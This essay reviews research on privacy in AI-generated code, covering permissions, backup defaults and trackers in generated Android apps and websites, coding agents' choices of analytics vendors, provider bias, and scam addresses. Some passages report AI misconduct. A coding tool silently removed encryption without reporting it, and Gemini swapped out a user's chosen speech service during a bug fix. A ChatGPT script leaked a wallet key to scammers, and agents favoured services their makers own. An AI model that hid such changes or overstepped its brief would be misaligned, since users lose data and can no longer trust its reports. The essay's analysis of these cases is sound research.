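The row on sending data is the closest to telemetry. It covers 846 apps, which had 2,316 separate paths by which sensitive data could reach the network. Chatous, a social app, sent the phone's Android ID, the user's preferences and the language setting in a single request. The language setting might help the app show the right text. But the Android ID is a persistent identifier, and Liao and colleagues suggest that a temporary one would have been enough.

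In other apps, an SDK sent the data. The SDK from Chartboost, an advertising company, reads the user's stored consent choices and forwards them to Chartboost's ad-tracking system. Liao and colleagues also found SDKs passing data to each other, possibly without the developer's knowledge.

### Thirty apps from neutral prompts

To test code models, Liao and colleagues wrote three prompts for each of the ten practices. Each prompt described an app's main functions in general terms and asked for a complete app, including its settings files. One asked for an app that shows the weather near the user's current location. Such an app has to request the location permission, read the location and send something to a weather service, and it can request, read or send more than it needs.

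The prompts went to three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and to Cursor, a coding agent whose row in the results also carries the name of Codex, OpenAI's coding system. The researchers then ran their detectors on the generated apps and checked the findings by hand. These are the risky instances they counted:

| Practice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cursor |
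|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Early permission requests | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reading unneeded data | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sending unneeded data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logging sensitive data | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Unrestricted backup | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Unsafe key storage | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Biometrics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unencrypted data | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| No limit on retention | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
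| **Total** | **46** | **57** | **59** | **57** |
| **Total without backup** | **26** | **29** | **31** | **29** |

Unrestricted backup makes up 104 of the 219 instances, or 47%. Excluding backup, each system produced 26 to 31 instances in 30 apps, or about one per app, although the instances may be concentrated in a few apps. Gemini's total is 11 to 13 lower than the others', and backup accounts for 8 of that difference.

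Only a quarter of the instances (54) involve asking for, reading or sending data. Among the 120 generated apps, there were 17 cases of reading too much data and 6 of sending too much. The other 31 are not excess collection in the ordinary sense. In 19 of them, the app asked for a permission before it needed it, which may annoy users but does not mean the app took more data. In the other 12, the app declared a permission it never used, so it collected nothing through that permission, though later code could.

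Six cases are very few, and Liao and colleagues do not describe them individually, so they could be anything from a call to an analytics company to a weather request that includes unneeded data. The detector probably missed some, too. If it found only 42% of cases, as FlowDroid did on DroidBench, the true number would be about 14. Sending unneeded data would still be a minor part of the total.

In most of the remaining instances, the model wrote code that stores data but left out a step to encrypt it, delete it later or keep it out of backups. A developer testing the app would see nothing wrong, because it works just as well without those steps. The models could write these steps, since every count fell to zero when the researchers added their own guidelines to the prompts.

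Liao and colleagues report only one set of generated apps per system, so small differences in the table, such as 2 logging cases for Cursor and 5 for Gemini, could easily be chance. The larger difference in retention cases, 8 for GPT-5.2 and 1 for Gemini, might reflect a real difference in how the models write storage code, but it would take a second run to tell.

### The backup default

The backup figure needs more care than the others because an app can be flagged for something its code never mentions. Android Developers, Google's documentation site, explains that apps built for Android 6.0 or later take part in automatic backup unless the developer turns it off. The setting is called `allowBackup`, and its default value is true. Here are three versions of the relevant line in an app's manifest, the file that describes the app to Android:

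```xml
<!-- Flagged: backup is on by default -->
<application android:label="Weather">

<!-- Not flagged: backup is off -->
<application android:label="Weather"
    android:allowBackup="false">

<!-- Not flagged: a separate file says what to copy -->
<application android:label="Weather"
    android:dataExtractionRules="@xml/backup_rules">
```

A model produces the first version if it does nothing about backup. Of the 4,577 popular apps in this category, 4,345 were flagged in the same way because they had kept the default. The other 232 had turned backup on explicitly. Other tools apply a similar rule. *Application backup allowed*, the documentation for a check in GitHub's code-analysis tool CodeQL, marks a manifest as bad if it sets `allowBackup` to true or leaves the setting out.

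The category is also quite different from tracking, since the backup gives the developer no extra data. According to Android Developers, the backup goes to a private folder in the user's own Google Drive, where other apps cannot read it. It runs only if the user has enabled backup on the phone, and on Android 9 or later the phone encrypts it with the user's PIN, pattern or password.

Developers still have reasons to restrict backup. An extra copy of a login token or a private message can leak, and Google suggests that developers consider turning backup off for apps that deal with sensitive information. Android also restores backed-up data whenever the user reinstalls an app, so a random ID saved in the app's preferences could return after the user had deleted the app. Google lists files with device-specific identifiers among those that developers typically exclude from backup, though its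 stated reason is that the app might misbehave.

For many small apps, however, backing up everything is probably what the user wants. If a diary app stores its entries only on the phone, someone who loses the phone without a backup loses the diary. Google also suggests turning backup off when an app can rebuild its data another way, such as from a server. Many popular apps with user accounts can do this, but probably fewer of the apps that a model writes from a short prompt can.

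### Do models amplify human practice?

Liao and colleagues conclude that models "act as amplifiers of existing coding practices". Their main evidence is that backup problems were common in both popular and generated apps, while biometric problems were absent from both. However, they do not calculate any rates for the generated apps.

A rough calculation is possible for the six practices where the detectors counted risky behaviour in the popular apps. Suppose that each instance in the generated apps comes from a different app:

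| Practice | Popular apps | Generated apps, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted backup | 46% | 67% to 93% |
| Unused permissions | 20% | 7% to 17% |
| Sending unneeded data | 9% | 3% to 7% |
| Early permission requests | 8% | 13% to 17% |
| Logging sensitive data | 7% | 7% to 17% |
| Reading unneeded data | 2% | 10% to 17% |

On these figures, the amplification ratio for backup is about 1.4 for Gemini and 2.0 for the other three systems. These ratios are too large to be chance. At the popular apps' rate, a system would have about 14 cases in 30 apps, but Gemini had 20 and the others had 28 each. The models appear to send unneeded data less often than the popular apps do, with 1 or 2 cases in 30 apps compared with an expected 2.6, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

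The backup comparison is statistically clear, but it is weak evidence of amplification because the two groups of apps are so different. Of the 9,875 popular apps, 1,749 had written backup rules, and another 3,549 had presumably turned backup off. An app with over ten million downloads has often had a paid team and years of maintenance. A small app that a model writes in one go is more like a developer's first prototype, and there is no figure for how often first prototypes have backup rules.

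Tracking may account for part of the gap. Liao and colleagues found that many of the rules in those 1,749 apps exclude files belonging to advertising and analytics SDKs, such as AppsFlyer and Vungle. So some popular apps pass the backup test because their developers had to deal with the data that trackers leave behind. A generated app with no trackers would have less need for such rules, but would fail the test without them.

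The popular apps' higher rate of unused permissions probably has a similar explanation. Old apps accumulate permissions that their developers forget to remove, and newly generated apps haven't had time to do so. For example, 248 of the popular apps still included a permission that Google deprecated in Android 5.0, apparently without using it. The popular apps' 20% rate is also overstated, because 23% of the flagged apps that the researchers checked for this problem were false alarms. Correcting for that lowers the rate to about 15%, which is within the range for the generated apps.

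The models look worse than people on reading data, logging and requesting permissions early, but the choice of prompts may explain the difference. Liao and colleagues wrote three prompts around each practice, so at least 10% of the generated apps offered a good opportunity to read too much data. Many popular apps may never access the contacts or files where this problem arises.

The detectors may also miss more in large commercial apps than in small generated ones, which would make the rates for human-written apps look too low. *Is Your Private Information Logged?* (2026) provides some independent evidence that logging is a problem in human-written apps. It examined logs from 83 popular Android apps and reports a "non-trivial" number of privacy leaks in them.

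People and models had little opportunity to mishandle biometric data, because Android's own biometric feature checks the fingerprint or face and gives the app only a success or failure result. Both groups used this feature, and both often left Android's backup setting unchanged. These two similarities are little evidence of whether the models learned bad habits from people's code, since both come from what the platform provides.

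The 1,114 F-Droid apps would have been a better comparison group. They are open source and many are small, so they are closer to the generated apps and to the public code that models learn from. Liao and colleagues used these apps only to define the ten practices and did not publish rates for the apps themselves. Running the same detectors on them would take fairly little work, though F-Droid's rules against tracking libraries would still make them unusual.

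### Who can see the data

An app can collect only what it needs and still show that data to too many people. The Android detectors mostly examine what happens on the phone, so they would miss this problem. Privacy International, a campaigning charity, came across it while building software with AI coding tools for *Bad Vibes* (2026). An experienced developer made a health app, a messaging server and a messaging client, and a novice made a website for hiking trail reviews.

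The health app is the most relevant. It let people record their medicines, doses, blood pressure, weight and anxiety scores, and share summaries with carers. The basic functions worked, and the tool offered multi-factor login for administrators. But the app gave administrators access to users' aggregated data by default. Privacy International objects that this fails to protect people's medical information from whoever runs the app, and suggests it may reflect the AI system's priorities.

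One app is not enough evidence for that suggestion. Administrator dashboards are common in business software, so a model could easily add one without being asked, but the prompt could also have asked for an administrator role. Privacy International does not publish its prompts or name the tool that built each project. Still, the example shows a privacy decision that someone reading the app's list of data fields would miss. Every field may have been necessary for the user and their carer, but the tool also chose to give an administrator a view of the data.

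The tool also generated thirty days of patient records for the health app, including realistic medicines and doses. Privacy International asks where such plausible data came from. The simplest explanation is that the model invented it, but the model may have memorised it. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* tested for memorisation using the personal details that models put into test inputs for their own code.

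The messaging projects had different problems. The first version of the client sent messages without encryption. When the developer asked for encryption, the tool wrote its own scheme, then tried a standard one that had been deprecated in 2024, and at one point removed the encryption without reporting the change. The app still sent and received messages, so a user who could not read the code could not have noticed. The server kept too little data, because it held information in temporary memory that it should have saved to a database, including the keys that identify the server to others.

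Privacy International does not report finding trackers or unnecessary data fields in any of the four projects, but it was not searching for them systematically. The projects do show how data handling can go wrong in ways that a count of permissions and network requests would not reveal.

Larger studies have found the same kind of exposure in apps that are already online. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source apps in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of the code. AI agents and then human reviewers checked a random sample of 200 that were live on the web, and found at least one security flaw in 91.0% of them. One of the most prominent types was broken access control, where a program fails to check whether someone is allowed to see what they ask for. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount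 of customer information this way.

These apps may have had good reason to hold the data they exposed, so the 91.0% does not measure excess collection. It also covers only AI-written apps, so it can't be used to judge whether people would have done better. The finding is still a reason to care about the storage problems in the Android study, because an intruder can reach any data that an app never deleted.

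Sometimes the hosting platform's settings, rather than the generated code, expose an app's data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes a search by Red Access, a security firm, for publicly accessible projects made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. The firm found 380,000, of which about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. The data included a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

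The companies disputed parts of this. Replit's chief executive said users choose whether an app is public, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public deliberately. Base44 and Lovable also complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Whoever is right, a model could write an app that collects and keeps only the data it needs, and a default the model did not set could still expose users' records on the open web.

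### Newer models

The models in the Android study date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. The closest substitute is *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study by Vanta, a company that sells compliance software. It tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 against requirements from SOC 2, a standard auditors use to judge how well a company protects its customers' data. Each of the four tasks had a neutral prompt and a second prompt that named the standard.

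In one task, the models wrote a program that accepts uploaded files and stores each user's name and email address. With the neutral prompt, the two older models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, each met 50% of the requirements, and Opus 5 met 75%. Neither older model included a plan for deleting data that was no longer needed, which matches the retention problems in the Android apps. Opus 4.8's program also had a page that showed anyone every stored name and email address, and Fable 5's let anyone download other people's files, but Opus 5's did neither.

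Vanta's original checklist included neither of these flaws. The researchers found them only after reading the code and adding new items, so they may have missed others.

Before the test, they put the odds at about even that at least one of the six upload programs would write a user's email address to its log. None did, including the three from neutral prompts. This could mean that newer models are less likely to log sensitive data than the ones Liao and colleagues tested, which did so in 2 to 5 cases each. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because an upload program differs from an Android app.

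In another task from *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, models wrote a tool for storing files on Amazon's cloud service. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each met 47% of the requirements. Two of the steps they left out were encrypting the files and blocking public access, which Amazon has done automatically for new storage since 2023. Counting these defaults raises each score to 60%. Leaving out a step was therefore sometimes harmless, but leaving out the backup setting on Android makes the platform copy more data.

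Vanta ran each combination of model, task and prompt once, so differences of one or two requirements mean little. Vanta also asked for the name and email address in the upload prompt, so the test could not show whether these models would have collected anything more on their own.

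## Do models add analytics and trackers, and whose services do they choose?

Websites built with AI tools seem to contain far fewer common trackers than the rest of the web, though the counts come from a marketing firm that offers its own tracker. When a developer asks a coding agent for error monitoring or analytics, the agent usually picks from a short list of services, and Google Analytics, the leading tool on the web, is not near the top.

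A developer who asks for crash reporting is asking for some data collection, so a monitoring tool in the resulting code doesn't show that models add tracking on their own. Sites whose owners asked only for a website are a better test.

### Websites built with AI tools

The marketing firm Harvv published two audits on 27 May 2026. One of them, *85 Vibecoded Sites, 0 Meta Pixels* (2026), used Google searches to find sites made with five AI tools: Lovable (39 sites), v0 (28), Replit (12), Cursor (4) and Bolt (2). A scanner downloaded each page's HTML and searched it for the code of known trackers. It found Google Analytics on 16 of the 85 sites and Google Tag Manager on one. It found no advertising pixels from Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn or Microsoft, and it detected no tracking on 76% of the sites.

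The larger audit, Harvv's *We audited 330 live Lovable apps. 98.5% have a high-severity defect* (2026), used the same scanner on apps at lovable.app addresses that Harvv got from the Internet Archive. Most of the "defects" are search-engine problems, such as a missing main heading. Google Analytics was on 20 of the apps (6.1%), and 29 had a tracker of any kind.

| Tracker | Live desktop pages (HTTP Archive) | 85 sites from five AI tools | 330 Lovable apps |
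|---|---|---|---|
| Any tracker | 75% | 24% | 8.8% |
| Google Analytics | 53% | 19% | 6.1% |
| Meta Pixel | 16% | 0% | 2.1% |

At the live web's rate, about 14 of the 85 sites would have had a Meta Pixel. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but how Harvv took its measurements could explain part of it.

HTTP Archive's figures come from the domains that a browser contacts, but Harvv read only the first file that the server sent. For a Lovable app, this file is typically 11 KB and contains little more than an empty container and a link to a script that builds the page in the visitor's browser. Harvv's scanner therefore missed anything the script added, which in most cases would have included the headline. This would explain most of the 98.2% of apps in which Harvv found no main heading, though Harvv's own explanation is that Lovable puts the headline in the wrong kind of HTML tag.

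The scanner probably caught most Google Analytics tags, since developers usually paste them into that first file. It would have missed an analytics package that the app's own script loads. Harvv says the scanner would also miss custom analytics code, but thinks Lovable rarely writes any.

The hosting company may also count visits, either from its server logs or with a script it adds when the owner publishes the site. Neither audit reports whether Lovable or Vercel does this, and neither lists those companies' analytics among the trackers it found. So a site with no detected tracker could still have analytics that neither the model nor the owner added.

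It is also unclear who decided to add each tag. Harvv did not see the prompts, so the owners of the 20 Lovable apps with Google Analytics may have asked for it or pasted it in themselves. Other owners may have removed a tag that the model had added, but this seems less common. If few did, 6.1% is roughly an upper limit on how often Lovable puts Google Analytics in that first file without being asked, at least for apps like these. The figure does not cover other kinds of tracking.

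The two audits give some indirect evidence that whether a site has analytics depends more on its owner than on the tool that built it. In the smaller audit, 21% of the Lovable sites had Google Analytics, or about 8 of 39. At the larger audit's rate of 6.1%, we would expect two or three, and eight or more would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 samples. Both groups of sites were built with the same tool, but Harvv found one group through Google and the other through the Internet Archive. Sites that turn up in a Google search are probably more likely to belong to people who promote them and want to count visitors.

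Some of the 85 sites may not have been built by AI. Harvv treated sites with a vercel.app address as the work of v0, an AI site builder made by the hosting company Vercel, but hand-written projects hosted on Vercel can have the same kind of address. Lovable addresses are better evidence, because Lovable hosts what its own tool builds.

Many of the sites may be hobby projects or abandoned experiments. Businesses that buy advertising usually have their own domain, and the larger audit left out every Lovable app that had moved to one. Harvv says that roughly half of the 85 sites had pricing pages, so some owners hoped to make money. Still, live websites in general are a poor comparison group for sites on free addresses. Running the same scanner on human-written sites at similar addresses would give a better comparison, and those sites might also have few trackers.

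Harvv has a commercial interest in finding little tracking. It treats missing tracking as a fault, and the article on Lovable apps offers to install Harvv's own tracking pixel. In the larger audit, Harvv calls all seven Meta Pixels misconfigured because it found no code to report sales or sign-ups to Meta. That code could easily have been in the apps' scripts, which the scanner did not read. The pixels matter for visitors' privacy even without that code, because loading Meta's script already makes the browser contact Meta.

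Harvv's explanation for the low numbers is plausible. Analytics tools need an account number that only the site's owner can supply, and people who ask for a landing page rarely mention tracking. A model could write a placeholder, but the tag would do nothing until the owner replaced it. If the account requirement is the main reason, models should be more likely to add data collection that needs no account, such as a visit counter that writes to the app's own database, but Harvv's scanner was not designed to find that.

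### Requests for error monitoring

The most detailed evidence on requests that do call for some data collection comes from Amplifying, a company that sells products to help makers of developer tools get coding agents to find and use them. Its customers have more reason to pay if they believe agents decide which tools succeed, so Amplifying has an interest in making the agents' choices look important. It has no obvious reason to favour one monitoring company over another, though some of those companies could be its customers.

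Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, four small starter projects: a project-management site, a Python data service, an invoicing app and a command-line tool. They asked for 20 kinds of tool, such as a database or a payment system, with five wordings for each and no product named in any prompt. They ran each suitable combination of prompt and project three times on each of three models, resetting the project after every prompt, and collected 2,430 responses.

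A separate copy of Claude Code read each response and recorded the main tool the agent chose. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these records by hand and found about 85% of them accurate. Some responses only recommended a tool or asked for permission to install it, so a recorded choice does not always mean that the agent wrote the code.

Of the 180 responses about monitoring, 160 had a clear main choice:

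| Choice | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, an error-monitoring service | 101 | 63.1% |
| Custom code | 35 | 21.9% |
| Prometheus, open-source software for server measurements | 12 | 7.5% |
| Pino, a logging library | 10 | 6.3% |

Sentry was the most common choice in all four projects. The published 95% interval for its share runs from 55% to 70%, but this treats the 160 responses as independent, when they came from only 20 combinations of wording and project. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same combination, the interval would be about 42% to 84%. But all three runs agreed in only 73% of cases, so the right interval lies between the two.

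### What an error monitor collects

Unlike advertising trackers, error monitors are meant to report program failures so that developers can fix them. However, they can collect personal data in the process.

A typical error report includes the error message, the part of the code that failed, the page address and details of the browser or phone. The server that receives the report also gets the device's IP address. Reports can include other personal details by accident, for example if the page address contains an email address or the error message includes what the user typed.

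Developers can also add personal data deliberately. Here is a simplified setup for an invented monitoring service:

```javascript
monitor.init({ project: "PROJECT-KEY" });
monitor.setUser({ id: user.id, email: user.email });
```

The first line is enough to report crashes. The second attaches the user's account ID and email address to each report. This helps a support team contact someone who lost their work, but also gives the monitoring company a record of what a named person was doing whenever something broke. A developer who asked only for crash reports has clearly asked for the first line, and a study of excess collection would count how often models add the second.

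Amplifying recorded which tool the agent chose, but not how the agent set it up. The 63.1% therefore measures a preference for one supplier, and none of those 101 responses is by itself evidence of excess collection. Users also generally can't tell what an app sends to crash-reporting and analytics services, which run in the background (*Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, 2025).

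Some of the tools that Claude Code suggested as alternatives collect more than errors. According to Amplifying's *Observability* page, Claude Code suggested Bugsnag, another error monitor, 24 times and LogRocket 19 times. LogRocket makes session replays, which let a developer watch what a user did on the page. Replays are far more detailed than crash reports, and a developer who takes the suggestion may not expect that.

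### Newer models write more of their own monitoring

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test later in 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable chose Sentry in 28 of 59 monitoring answers (47%) and wrote its own monitoring code in 25 (42%). Across the five models Amplifying has tested, the share of monitoring answers that used custom code rose from 12% for Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, to 24%, 32% and 35% for the Opus models and 42% for Fable.

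Custom monitoring may keep the data with the developer, since an error logger that writes to the app's own server involves no outside company. But custom code can collect as much data as a commercial tool, or more, and a scanner that looks for known trackers won't detect it. The rise in custom monitoring also makes it harder to compare newly generated apps with older ones by counting SDKs.

Developers may later send this data to another company. In 11 of the 25 custom versions, Fable did not send data to Sentry but named it as a later replacement. In one case, it wrote that a single function call would connect Sentry without any changes to the rest of the code.

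Fable's reasons partly support Harvv's explanation for the lack of trackers. Fable's stated reason for writing its own login system instead of using Supabase, a hosted database and login service, was that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". Most analytics tools have the same requirement. But this is one remark about a login system, and Amplifying did not test whether free accounts or ready-made keys would change what the models choose.

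### Analytics bundled with other features

A model can introduce an analytics product when a developer asks for something else. The clearest example is feature flags, switches that turn part of a program on or off, sometimes only for certain users. A simple flag needs no data about users.

When developers asked Fable for feature flags, it usually wrote them itself (32 of 45 answers). In another 12 answers (27%), it chose PostHog, an analytics company that also offers flags. PostHog's share in the February study, which tested older models, was 3.8%. When asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable chose PostHog all nine times, and the reasons it gave included the analytics and session replay in the same tool. On the same prompt, Opus 4.8 chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once.

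This is the closest that Amplifying's studies come to unrequested tracking. The developer asked for switches, and the model treated the product's ability to record users' behaviour as an advantage. But this shows only which product the model chose. Amplifying did not report whether the generated code turned the analytics on, which depends on the settings. A useful follow-up would be to run the 12 apps and see what they send.

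OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, made a similar choice with a different company. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave Codex and Claude Code the same prompts in the same projects. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI owns and which combines feature flags, experiments and analytics, in 20 of 75 feature-flag answers (27%). Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never chose it. In the published example, the developer had asked for flags and A/B testing, which compares how users respond to two versions of a feature, so the request already involved some measurement.

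Claude Code similarly favored Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic owns, choosing it in 19 of 30 answers, compared with 4 of 30 for Codex. Ong cautions that the figures do not prove deliberate steering, since documentation, training data and default instructions could all produce the same pattern.

The Statsig result matters more for privacy than the Bun result because Statsig can receive data about the people who use the finished app, while Bun runs the developer's code. If an agent recommends an analytics service that its maker owns, the maker may receive data about people who have never used the agent. Hosting can have a similar effect. Another Amplifying benchmark found that Dots, an OpenAI agent, builds apps on OpenAI's platform by default instead of using outside services.

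None of Amplifying's studies measures how often agents add a tracker that nobody asked for. The February study had no category for analytics, and it recorded one main tool for most responses. If Claude Code had added an analytics script while setting up a payment page, the results would show only the payment company. Ong and Vikati have published all the raw responses, so anyone could search the ones about payments, databases or styling for analytics code. This would be an easy first test, though the responses may not include every file the agent wrote.

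### Requests for analytics

In July 2026, Ong and Vikati's *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (2026) included requests for product analytics. The study compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, each inside its maker's coding agent. Every request had an English and a Chinese version, and neither mentioned a company or a country. These are the results for analytics, with 30 answers in each column:

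| Service | Sonnet 5, English | Sonnet 5, Chinese | Kimi K3, English | Kimi K3, Chinese | GLM-5.2, English | GLM-5.2, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostHog | 73% | 50% | 87% | 77% | 57% | 53% |
| Sensors Data (Chinese) | – | – | – | 17% | – | 30% |
| Umeng (Chinese) | – | – | – | – | – | 20% |

A dash means the service was not among the model's five most common choices. An answer could name several services, which happened more often in Chinese. With 30 answers, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points or more. Still, GLM-5.2 seems to send users' data to different companies, and possibly to a different country, depending on the language the developer asks in.

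Google Analytics was not among the five most common choices for any model in either language. Firebase Analytics, Google's tool for apps, appeared in 13% of Sonnet 5's English answers. The models' preferences are quite different from those of site owners on the live web and look more like the list of popular GitHub repositories, where PostHog came first. However, Amplifying's starter projects are typical of software companies and may favour the tools those companies use.

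This weakens the evidence from the website audits. Harvv's results for the Lovable apps list Google Analytics, Meta Pixel, Google's advertising pixel and Microsoft Clarity. If the models behind Lovable choose similar services to these three models, any analytics they added would more likely be PostHog. Developers often install PostHog as a package, which would put it in the script that Harvv's scanner did not read. Nothing suggests that Lovable adds PostHog without being asked, but a scan for Google Analytics tags could easily miss it.

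### How strongly models prefer certain providers

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found similar preferences across a much wider range of services. It calls this provider bias, a consistent preference for particular companies when the prompt doesn't ask for them. The researchers collected 30 scenarios that need an outside service or library, such as speech recognition, sending email or processing payments, and divided them into 145 specific requirements.

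They used these to make 17,014 prompts for six kinds of task. In one kind, the model wrote new Python code from a description. In the other five, the prompt included code that already used a particular service, and the model had to debug it, translate it into Java, add unit tests, add a feature or remove dead code. GPT-4o wrote the original code for these five, and the researchers deleted lines or inserted useless ones where the task required.

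They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V2.5. All seven date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The models gave 591,083 usable responses, and a program identified the service in each from library names, keywords and web addresses.

For new code, Zhang and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists often use for inequality of income. Suppose *n* providers appear in a scenario, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the numbers of times that a model chose each of them, from lowest to highest. Then:

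Gini = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ)

The index is 0 if the model chooses every provider equally often, and it approaches 1 if the model nearly always chooses one provider out of many. For example, if a model chooses five providers 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times, the numerator is 326 and the denominator is 5 × 100 = 500, so the index is about 0.65.

The median across models and scenarios was 0.80. Averages for individual models ranged only from 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V2.5. Speech recognition was the most concentrated scenario, with an average of 0.91. More than 78% of the code the seven models wrote for it used Google's services, as did 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's code. The models spread their choices more evenly for login systems (0.66) and file storage (0.69).

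The index also depends on the number of providers. If one company gets 80 of 100 choices and twenty others get one each, the index is 0.75, compared with 0.65 in the example above, although the leading company's share is the same. This makes scenarios with many rarely used providers look more concentrated, so the leading company's share is usually easier to interpret.

Google was the most common provider overall, leading in 27% to 43% of the scenarios, depending on the model. This is partly because Google has a suitable service in 28 of the 30 scenarios, while Amazon has one in 20 and Microsoft in 18. In the 15 scenarios where all three have a service, the models generally favored Amazon, then Google, and rarely Microsoft. Gemini, which Google makes, favored Google in 8 of the 15.

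The models' preferences only partly followed market share. For cloud hosting, more than 30% of the generated code used Amazon, close to the 32% market share the paper cites, but only 2% used Microsoft Azure, which has 23% of the market. Zhang and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so they could not test whether Azure is also rare there.

### Replacing a service in the user's code

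Models replaced a service that the user had already chosen in 11,582 (2.0%) of the 571,057 responses to prompts with existing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often (3.9%), and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 did it least often (1.4%). The paper also reports rates of 25% to 39%, but those come from a small test set that the researchers filled with prompts known to cause replacements.

Models made the most replacements when debugging or translating code, probably because they often rewrite much of the program for these tasks. The replacement rate was only 0.3% when they added tests or features. Google was the most common new provider, at 14.9% of replacements, so models switched the user's code to a Google service in roughly 0.3% of all responses. Many of the other replacements swapped one ordinary Python library for another, and these libraries may not send data anywhere.

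One researcher's experience shows how such a replacement can affect privacy. The researcher was writing a program to control lights and other household devices by voice, using Dragonfly, an open-source framework that can work with the speech recogniser built into Windows. Missing lines had caused a bug, and the researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix it. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same request, added the missing lines and kept Dragonfly.

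Zhang and colleagues object mainly to the cost, because Google charges for use of its service and the researcher's organisation already had free alternatives. But the change would also send Google recordings of people talking at home. A detector that looks for analytics tools would not flag the new version, and the program would still turn on the lights.

A model's preference for certain providers can therefore change who receives users' data, even if the program collects no more of it. An email service receives users' email addresses, a speech service their voices, and a storage service their files. If most generated apps use the same few companies, each company receives data from many unrelated apps and can more easily link the records about one person.

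This does not show that the companies track anyone. A speech service needs the audio to transcribe it, and its terms and the account's settings determine whether it keeps the recordings or links them to a person. Every prompt in the study described a task that called for an outside service or library, so the study did not measure how often a model would add one to a program that needed none.

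## Do models write in unsafe addresses and credentials?

Code models sometimes write scam site addresses into programs and put passwords or access keys directly in source code. Researchers have measured both, although the highest rates come from prompts chosen because they had already led to unsafe output. A scam address can send users' data to a stranger, and an exposed key can give a stranger access to data that a service already holds. Scam addresses and real keys are also distinctive enough to search for in public code, so they can provide better evidence about training data than an ordinary analytics call.

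### When a hard-coded address becomes a privacy problem

Almost every program that uses the internet contains addresses. A weather app might have these lines:

```python
FORECAST_URL = "https://api.weather.example/v1/forecast"
requests.post(FORECAST_URL, json={"city": city})
```

The endpoint is hard-coded, meaning it is written in the source code rather than in a settings file. This is normal, and harmless if the developer chose this weather service and knows what it does with the requests. But whoever runs the server receives everything the program sends.

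If a model picks the address, the server may belong to a criminal. The model may also invent a plausible address that nobody owns. Requests to it fail until someone registers the domain and starts receiving the data. Or the address may belong to a company that the developer never chose, as when Gemini switched a voice-control program to Google's speech service. Hard-coding makes these mistakes slower to fix, because the developer has to find the line and, for a phone app, get every user to install an update.

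### How one user lost $2,500

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a script that contained a scam address. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Scam2Prompt*, using the conversation the user published.

The user wanted a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, then a general version that used a legitimate library. The user then asked for one that bought from a particular trading platform, which was genuine but had no official trading API. ChatGPT's new script used an endpoint run by scammers and sent them the private key to the user's wallet.

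A private key gives complete control of a wallet, so no legitimate service asks for it. Normally the user's computer signs each transaction with the key and sends only the signature. The script also had syntax errors, and the user debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds without noticing the larger problem. The scammers emptied the wallet within 30 minutes of the first successful run.

They had advertised their fake interface on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site where developers share such interfaces. Their documentation used nearly the same words as the user's request. Chen and colleagues do not establish whether the address in ChatGPT's answer came from training data or a web search. The models in their main experiments had no search tool.

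### Coding requests made from scam sites

Chen and colleagues investigated whether this was an isolated case. They started with two public blocklists of scam sites, one with 187,555 addresses from MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and one with 119,828 from the security company PhishFort. Across both lists, 28,570 pages still loaded and had readable content.

A script extracted the visible text of each page and passed it to a language model, which wrote short coding prompts based on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each did this in turn, producing about 265,000 prompts in total. Those three models and DeepSeek-V3 then each wrote a program for nearly every prompt, for a total of over a million programs.

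The researchers extracted the web addresses from the code and checked them with ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged any of its addresses. On average, 4.24% of programs were counted as malicious. The rate ranged from 3.19%, when Llama 4 Scout wrote the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code, to 5.94%, when GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts and GPT-4o wrote the code.

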